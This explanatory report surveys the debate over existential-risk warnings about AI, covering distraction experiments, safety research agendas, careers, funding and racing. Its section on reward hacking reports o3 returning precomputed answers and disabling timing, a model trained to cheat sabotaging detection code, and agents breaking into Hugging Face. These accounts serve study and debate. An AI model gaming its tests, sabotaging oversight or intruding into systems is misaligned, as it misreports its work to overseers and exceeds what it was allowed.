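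The evidence on how companies frame the debate is weaker. In one example, from February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In another, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example rules out that the companies prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future. Researchers could get better evidence by reading what the companies told legislators.

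On legislation, the paper cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Thorstad cites SB 1047 as a sign of how much influence concern about existential risk has gained over policy. Both readings can be right, because California's legislators spent time on SB 1047 and still passed the bills on deepfakes, but we can't know what other bills they would have written without it.

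Swoboda and his co-authors also reject the second premise, since attention to one danger from AI can draw attention to others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may reduce present harms but do little about extinction. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which is reasonable for the four effects they consider. But their version of the argument omits the explanation that Richards and colleagues gave, so distraction could still happen even if their version fails. If time and attention are scarce, warnings of extinction could displace other subjects without any hype, lobbying or corporate framing.

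### What readers thought after the warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on 10,800 individual readers. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

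Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that this mixed two ideas, so they added separate questions on how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third experiment, participants considered existential harm much less likely than immediate harm but expected the two to have about the same impact.

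The table shows how ratings differed between people who read about existential threats and the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it three or four tests would normally fall below 0.05 by chance.

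| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
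| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. The difference was a modest 0.28 on a five-step scale, as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one step. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, whereas the distraction argument predicts that they would fall.

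The one exception is the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly warns that the public will accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of avoiding an apocalypse. The fall of 0.42 points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it did not recur in the third experiment. The third result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among Americans, but the two results differ by more than chance would usually explain. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them, so either difference might be responsible. Repeating the third experiment in Britain would be a cheap way to test whether nationality matters.

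These experiments are good evidence that one frightening article doesn't make readers forget about biased software, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such articles. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas legislators with limited time have to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and measure support for a petition in their earlier experiments, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the separate ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

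### Tracking attention outside the laboratory

In 2023 Grunewald, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety camp, looked for signs of distraction in public records. Swoboda and his co-authors rely on this work for much of their case. Grunewald found that Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. In a statistical model of the searches, greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

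Donations for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so they may have decided to give some of this money before the warnings. Grunewald regarded each piece of evidence as weak, and the search model could not account for everything that makes people look up a subject.

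A deeper difficulty is that attention to AI as a whole was growing quickly. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to spend 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and now gives 40% of its AI time to existential risk. If its total rises to 200 hours, present harms get 120, more than before, but if it rises only to 150, they get 90. Even in the first case, warnings of extinction might have reduced the time spent on present harms, because the success of ChatGPT alone might have persuaded the committee to spend 150 hours on them. Grunewald's figures show that interest in present harms did not collapse, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the warnings.

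More recent studies suggest that existential risk takes up little space in the news and has not displaced coverage of present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage from 27 countries and sorted the risks into six groups. Existential risks came fifth, behind social, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones, though they came fourth in Europe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave misinformation more prominence than researchers did. In a large collection of academic papers on AI risk, misinformation was only the seventh most common type, mentioned in 46% of the papers. Both studies predate the warnings of September 2026, however, and editors' choice of stories may have little effect on what ministers read.

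*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The article also argues that people in poorer countries lose out either way, because neither the apocalyptic picture nor the usual list of immediate harms describes their situation well, a problem that would be hidden if all present harms were counted together.

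A better test would track what legislatures write. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other AI documents on how fully each covers 24 types of risk. The project's archive includes most federal laws and regulations on AI since 2020, both proposed and enacted. Researchers could use it to check whether sections on discrimination shrank in the years when sections on loss of control grew. They would still need to separate the effect of warnings about superintelligence from the effect of elections, which can change a legislature's interests much faster.

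The best evidence that some present harms are receiving less attention comes from corporate research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. Company researchers increasingly worked on alignment and on testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. Adjusted for shared authorship, the companies produced eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

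Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and "x-risk ideology", but their data can't separate the two. A company that cared only about profit would also study how to make its models follow instructions, and might avoid publishing evidence that its products discriminate. Universities did not do much better overall, with about 6% of their papers dealing with areas the study considers high-risk, such as medicine, finance and persuasion, compared with 4% of companies' papers. Fear of superintelligence may have contributed to the gap, but a decline in research on bias doesn't show what caused it.

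### When worries compete and when they help each other

Attention to one risk takes attention from another when the total is fixed. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 had four roundtables on risks, three on subjects connected with existential risk and one on democracy, human rights and fairness. Adding a second session on fairness would have meant lengthening the summit or dropping another session. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and Swoboda and his co-authors add that climate summits likewise concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. This division of work is sensible if the other bodies do their share.

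Budgets and staff are also limited, but resources taken from work on a present harm don't always go to superintelligence. When Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But the announcement doesn't mention superintelligence, and the institute's new priorities included fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Fraud and child abuse are present harms too, so the government was partly choosing among present harms.

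Some research could help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Richards and his co-authors oppose making extinction a global priority, yet they support research on detecting manipulative behaviour that AI systems develop without their engineers intending it. Such methods could protect people from today's chatbots and might also expose a more capable system that was deceiving its operators. Brauner and Chan, who take the risk of extinction seriously, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent it.

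Rules can also serve both purposes. Gebru and colleagues criticized the pause letter but agreed with its proposal for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic media. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about a superintelligence that manipulates voters could both support that proposal. They would find it harder to agree on whether companies should be free to publish their models. Richards and his co-authors accept that limits on open release make sense if the goal is to prevent an autonomous AI beyond human control, but warn that such limits may interfere with other rules meant to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies.

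Arvind Narayanan, one of the main proponents of the normal-technology view, once believed the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had worried about distraction in advocacy as well as in individual opinion. But he said that since Biden's executive order, campaigners on existential risk and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

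Access to company data is one cause both camps could share. Strauss and his co-authors want AI companies to let approved researchers study records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. Researchers could use these records both to measure bias and to spot early signs that someone had disabled a model's safeguards for a catastrophic purpose. Companies currently keep most of these records private, so outsiders in both camps have to rely on incidents reported in the press.

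## Does the fear change what researchers work on?

Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, so researchers who fear one have had to find smaller problems to work on. They published several lists of such problems between 2014 and 2020. Researchers with similar worries about the distant future wrote four of these lists, but some stated those worries more openly than others. Comparing the lists helps show which topics depend on the fear and which would probably have attracted researchers without it.

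### Four research agendas

The earliest of the four, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), came out on 23 December 2014 with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), ten days before the Puerto Rico conference that led to the open letter. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure it lets people correct their mistakes. They looked for problems that few others were studying and that people could not safely leave for later machines to solve. They considered methods of proving that software meets its specification crucial, but left them out because many researchers were already working on them. Most of what remained was mathematics and philosophy, such as the question of how a machine could come to trust a successor more intelligent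 than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein defended this focus on theory with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move does not follow from the position as each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play in principle, by searching through a branching tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers needed the idea before they could design sensible shortcuts. Engineers built today's leading AI models without first having a comparable theory, by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, and they still understand poorly how the models work. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that this might happen and thought it would be dangerous, so the models' success doesn't refute them, though it did leave their agenda with less to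 offer the engineers.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the agenda that the Future of Life Institute attached to its 2015 letter. They began with near-term questions, including which jobs AI would replace, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, and how to protect privacy. They then listed four kinds of technical work: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people really want, keeping intruders out, and keeping people in control. The second half covers the same four for far more capable systems, and it is the only part that discusses superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. They argued that the chance of such systems need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, as people insure their homes against an unlikely fire. The comparison is fair as far as probability goes, but research has no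 equivalent of an insurer's promise to pay, because it may fail to prevent a disaster.

A year later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) mentioned superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals only briefly. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to have a useful discussion of accidents, and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, cheat on its measure of cleanliness, or experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket. It might also do work that nobody had time to check, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor. For each problem, they discussed possible solutions and suggested experiments that researchers could start immediately.

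Critch and Krueger (2020) made human extinction the subject of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They described 29 research directions that might make extinction less likely and considered how each could backfire. They avoided relying on the idea of superintelligence because they thought an AI system could irreversibly take control from humanity without matching people at everything.

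The four agendas share much of their content, however openly they discuss extinction. All four include methods for learning what people want by observing them, and all at least mention the problem of designing a machine that won't resist being switched off. They differ on less central topics. MIRI's puzzle about trusting a smarter successor matters little to someone who only wants a better cleaning robot. Critch and Krueger's concern with survival led them to consider situations involving many people and many AI systems. They imagine Alice, a small business owner who pays a marketing firm to improve her blog's search ranking. She hands over the layout, then the headlines, and finally all the writing. Nothing has malfunctioned, but Alice no longer has a role. Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to look for roles in which nobody would have much reason to replace a person with an AI system.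 An economist worried about jobs might have raised the same question, but studying one robot's accidents does not lead to it.

Critch and Krueger also suggested two reasons why other researchers rarely mentioned extinction. Most work that might help prevent it also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain, and the subject's association with science fiction put academics off. If Critch and Krueger are right, counting the papers that mention extinction will miss some of the work that fear inspired. But researchers who weren't afraid could have written many of the same papers, so a paper's content is weak evidence of why someone wrote it.

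### How one worry became a measurable failure

The problem of AI systems cheating on their measure of success has moved furthest from thought experiment to measurement. Engineers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that should rise when the system does what they want. Training adjusts the system to make this number as high as possible, so if the rule for awarding points has a flaw, the system may learn to exploit it, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

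Russell and his co-authors took a simple example from the standard AI textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner earns points for the dirt it collects, and it can also empty its bin. Suppose each gram of dust earns one point, so cleaning a room with 100 grams of dust earns 100 points. If the robot tips the dust back onto the floor and collects it nine more times, its total rises to 1,000. The floor is no cleaner than after the first round, so the designers should have rewarded a clean floor instead.

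Soares and Fallenstein were concerned that a much more capable system, if its reward depended on what it observed, could do well by seizing control of its observations. They argued that punishing it for trying would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. They had no such system to study, but they cited a 2002 experiment in which researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution.

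Amodei and colleagues turned these examples into a research topic by asking what causes the cheating. One cause is that a system sees only part of the world, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Another is that designers often reward something that usually accompanies success. If cleaning well takes a lot of bleach, designers might reward a robot for using bleach, and the robot could then pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A third cause is that some physical device has to calculate the reward, and a capable system might tamper with that device.

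In 2016, Amodei and his co-authors suggested several defences against AI systems that cheat to earn their rewards, including combining different rewards and preventing the system from learning how its reward works. Engineers could also set "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and stop any system that exploited one. Amodei and his co-authors recognised that a sufficiently capable system might notice a trip wire and cheat somewhere else. They could already point to AI systems that won video games by exploiting glitches, but they described most work on the problem as theoretical.

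By 2025, researchers could measure reward hacking in the leading commercial models. In June of that year, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the grading software had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing. On another set of tasks, mostly in software, METR found cheating in only eight of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR thought the rates differed probably because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. That fits the 2016 suggestion of hiding how the reward works, though the two sets of tasks differed in other ways too.

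METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time. A model can evidently give the right answer about cheating and still cheat during a task. Thorstad's test, in which GPT-4o gave sensible moral reasons for refusing a monstrous plan, therefore may not show how the model would act.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat also starts to behave worse in other ways. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on exercises where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained. When they asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the result shows that learning to cheat can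 lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens by accident. They also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, took the same kind of behaviour outside the test. The people who worried early were therefore right that more capable systems would keep exploiting badly designed measures, in cleverer ways. They also predicted that such a system would deceive people until it could overpower them, which remains untested. Companies would have had to study the problem eventually even without this fear, because a coding assistant that fakes its test results is a bad product, but people who worried about superintelligence probably got the work started several years sooner.

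### What counts as safety research

The field's descriptions of itself give some support to critics who think its research agenda is skewed towards extinction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad definition of AI safety, which includes work on bias and privacy, with a narrow one, which covers mainly or only catastrophes from future systems. They argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but follow the narrow one in practice. Their evidence includes how safety organisations and researchers describe their own work. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest danger civilisation has faced.

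Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult. This is plausible, but they argue for it philosophically and do not measure the effect. A broad label could also conceal neglect. If a government doubled its "AI safety" budget and spent all the new money on making image recognition more accurate, this would do little for people worried about discrimination or people worried about extinction. Even the broad definition leaves out some of what AI ethicists study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others because these are not mainly about reducing harm.

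The papers look much less apocalyptic than researchers' descriptions of themselves. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research and followed up references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted these by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or blurred images. The smallest of the eight groups covered undesirable behaviour, including systems that rewrite their own code or resist correction. This group included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

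Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering behind aircraft and medicines. They worry that presenting it as a campaign against extinction keeps useful researchers away and makes people who doubt the danger resist safety measures in general. Their method somewhat favours this conclusion. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and "robust" is common in ordinary papers on classifying data. They also left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where people who worry about superintelligence do much of their writing, and their search ended in November 2023. Silva later counted conference papers, which avoids some of these problems, and also found very few on controlling untrustworthy AI.

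When accused of skewing research, supporters of safety research often reply that their work also makes today's systems more reliable. The overlap between the four agendas supports this reply, and Critch and Krueger call it "a feature, not a bug". But unreliability is only one of the problems an AI system can have. If a face-recognition program copes better with blurred photographs, a government can use it to follow protesters more accurately. Critch and Krueger, who support safety research, also warn that a method that works on today's systems but fails on more capable ones could give people a false sense of security.

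It is also unclear how far donors decide which safety topics researchers study. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from the news outlet Transformer, gives the example of the rapid growth of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, called the trend "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Yet *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. The two accounts are compatible if companies pay for much of the work themselves, since the salaries they pay do not appear in grant records. More generally, the analysis found that funding and research rarely arrived in a topic together,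 which is evidence against the view that researchers simply follow the grants.

### Who changes career?

Machine-learning researchers had begun to approve of safety research well before ChatGPT. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of those surveyed wanted their field to give safety higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the increase may come from different definitions, since the later survey described safety broadly, as making systems robust, trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Researchers can also express approval without changing careers, which can take years of work.

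Yoshua Bengio made such a change after sharing the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He turned increasingly to safety after ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2025 he launched a non-profit called LawZero. It aims to build what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio has said that fear of losing control of AI led him to change direction. The fear clearly affected his choice of project too, because AI companies were then competing to build agents that act. But he and Jacob Tsimerman were already famous and could take the risk, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a typical doctoral student does.

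Younger researchers usually enter AI safety through a training scheme. MATS, one of the best known, pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS says that about 80% of its former participants work in AI safety. Many might have found safety jobs without it, because applicants already want to work in the field and such a selective scheme chooses those most likely to succeed.

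In 2023, Coefficient Giving's team for recruitment and training surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes about what had influenced their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding among their four main influences. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was named by 11%, and Bostrom's by 4%. Meeting people therefore seems to matter more than reading the famous arguments, although a book may first lead a student to join a group.

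The team surveyed people who had entered the field or were likely to, partly to judge its own grants. University groups influenced 82 of the respondents. That would be about one in 12 members if the groups had 1,000 in all, but about one in 600 if they had 50,000. The published figures also don't show what the respondents would have done otherwise, so nobody can use them to work out which other fields lost researchers.

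Asya also tells the stories of eight people, some of whom fear led into AI research when they might otherwise have done something else. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied machine learning up to doctoral level to prepare for safety work, then paused his doctorate and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Another man had been a climate activist and modelled nuclear winter before he turned to AI. A third person took a semester off to study AI safety, decided research was not for her, and now works on projects that help the field grow. Asya chose people whose work she admires, so the stories show how such moves can happen but not how common they are.

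Departures are even harder to count. A student who chooses medicine because AI seems too dangerous attracts no attention, unlike Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, as *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported.

The field's largest donor and its critics agree on a surprising amount. Ahmed and colleagues begin *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI's future and takes a job at an AI company. They argue that the community sustains itself because its careers advice, forums, forecasts, research and prizes reinforce one another. Asya's survey is good evidence for the first part of that story. She considers the influence a success, while Ahmed and her colleagues want outsiders to examine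 the moral beliefs that students pick up along with the technical skills.

### Stigma and conformity

For years, an academic who brought up superintelligence risked ridicule. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote in 2015 that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", though much of it was about jobs, law and ordinary software. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. MIRI later reissued its agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a title that no longer included the word "superintelligence". They may have wanted to seem more respectable, but the new title also describes the mathematics better.

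These are mostly recollections, and it is hard to know how much research the stigma prevented. The stigma has certainly weakened, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. But Field and his colleagues' 2025 interviews suggest that the stigma had not disappeared from universities.

Researchers inside the safety community face pressure to agree that the danger is great. The same few donors pay for training schemes, research groups and independent evaluators, and researchers often live with, date and hire one another. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the outlet had little to gain by exaggerating the problem.

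Such ties do not show that anyone has changed a result to please a donor. The more likely danger is that researchers who expect to find dangerous behaviour will see it too readily. A group of scientists made this criticism of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared it to the study of ape language about fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the signs apes made. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Wider peer review might help, but Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities often avoided academic journals and conferences. Some told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

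Researchers at AI companies face a different kind of pressure. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of communications, policy and legal staff who checked papers for anything that might embarrass the company. He said most of their comments were about appearances, not the quality of the research. He also said researchers sometimes decided not to start a project because they expected the reviewers to block it, an effect that a count of papers would not show. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would become than about its drawbacks. Both were speaking about one company, and the first spoke anonymously.

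## Does the fear hold AI back or drive it on?

Critics make two opposite complaints about people who warn of superintelligence. Some think the warnings will reduce the funding and political support that AI research needs. Others think the warnings are good advertising, because investors will pay a great deal for a share in a machine powerful enough to end the world. These critics also think the warnings push companies to build such a machine before a rival does. Both complaints could be partly true, since the same warning might put off a legislator and attract an investor.

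### The prediction that alarm would starve AI research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2016), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster technological progress, argued that unnecessary panic could discourage public and private investment in AI. It made the argument in January 2016 when announcing the winner of its annual Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. "Alarmists" about an AI apocalypse had been among the ten nominees (ITIF, 2015) and won the public vote. The announcement named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

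ITIF published a longer version of the case in June. It argued that most people understand AI poorly, that critics and a press seeking clicks had taken advantage of this, and that policymakers might respond by slowing the technology down, which would slow income growth and progress in health care. ITIF called AI systems tools, "no different than shovels or tractors", and listed five myths about them, including the beliefs that AI would cause human extinction, destroy people's privacy and enable bias. Researchers who study present harms often complain that fear of superintelligence distracts from their work, but ITIF treated warnings about those harms as part of the same panic.

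The Stanford One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence began in December 2014 to assess AI and its effects on people for a century, and its first panel of experts reported in September 2016 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). The panel warned that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps would slow its development or "drive it underground" (quoted by Christian in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*). Either would hold back work on making AI safe and reliable, so on this view even someone who cares only about safety should want the public to be calm about AI.

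Safety research has grown since 2016, even as the warnings got much louder, and now makes up a much larger share of the papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Companies do keep more of their research secret than they did then, but competition explains that at least as well as public suspicion does. The panel's prediction applied only if society approached the technology "primarily" with fear, though, and it hardly did, since people bought AI products in enormous numbers.

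Private investors have not behaved as ITIF feared. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering, a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. That is more than 40 times what all the safety funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Anthropic had told buyers in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

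Investors may have taken this as ordinary legal caution, since companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus. Investment might also have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. But if alarm seriously deterred investors, a company that put the risk of extinction in writing should have had some trouble raising money.

Some AI researchers shared ITIF's worry. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey he wrote before the one with Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy recalls that after an article on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried about its effect on the development and funding of AI research. He doesn't mention any lost grants. The story is better evidence of pressure on people who study the dangers than of damage to AI research, because a junior researcher who received such a message might well have chosen another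 subject.

### Fear as a reason to build

Ten days before ITIF published its nominees, Musk helped launch OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose backers pledged $1 billion. So the best-known of the people accused of opposing AI investment was already funding AI research. That May, Sam Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was writing privately, not to promote anything, but he showed at least as much concern about Google as about AI itself.

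Fear played a clearer part in the founding of Anthropic. Seven OpenAI employees left to start the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, former employees told Nolan. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It now has more than 5,000 employees and competes directly with OpenAI.

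A simple game shows how people who are sincerely afraid can end up in a race. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down.

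Greater fear does not necessarily solve the problem. If a catastrophe would harm both companies no matter which one caused it, a company that slows down alone gets little protection. And if each company thinks it is the more careful one, each will believe that the world is safer if it wins. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reasoned roughly this way.

Fear of superintelligence probably brought some AI systems forward, but nobody can tell whether by months or by years. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and other companies would surely have used it even without that fear. Anthropic's founders were already building such models at OpenAI, so their leaving added no researchers to the field at first. It did add a competitor, and competition usually makes companies move faster.

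### Fear as advertising

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more cynical argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025). He points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the people building it. He argues that warning of catastrophe makes them look indispensable, and that claiming to be more responsible than their rivals lets them justify going faster. As he puts it, "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness." He thinks safety teams also help these companies, because a company whose staff publish papers on preventing extinction can make ordinary regulation look trivial.

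He also argues that the predictions are conveniently timed. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades", which is soon enough to justify investing now but delays any accountability for the forecast. This was a reasonable criticism of many older forecasts, but it fits the warnings of September 2026 less well, because the Anthropic employees who spoke out then were talking about the next few years.

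O'Sullivan's explanation of the investment in AI is weaker. He says that belief in "humanity's last invention" explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI. But he notes that Microsoft has put OpenAI's models into many of its products, which is reason enough for a software company to invest. His best example also suggests a commercial motive. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that it was "never about saving humanity". If he is right, the companies would race for profit even if nobody feared superintelligence, so the warnings may help them raise money but cannot be the main cause of the race.

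Newport disagrees with him about motives, although both think that talk of superintelligence does harm. He believes the companies are sincere, and that this makes them dangerous. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. He blames this attitude for the break-in at Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of AI agent, gave it dangerous features and removed its restrictions, because the company was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it considered a milestone towards superintelligence. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

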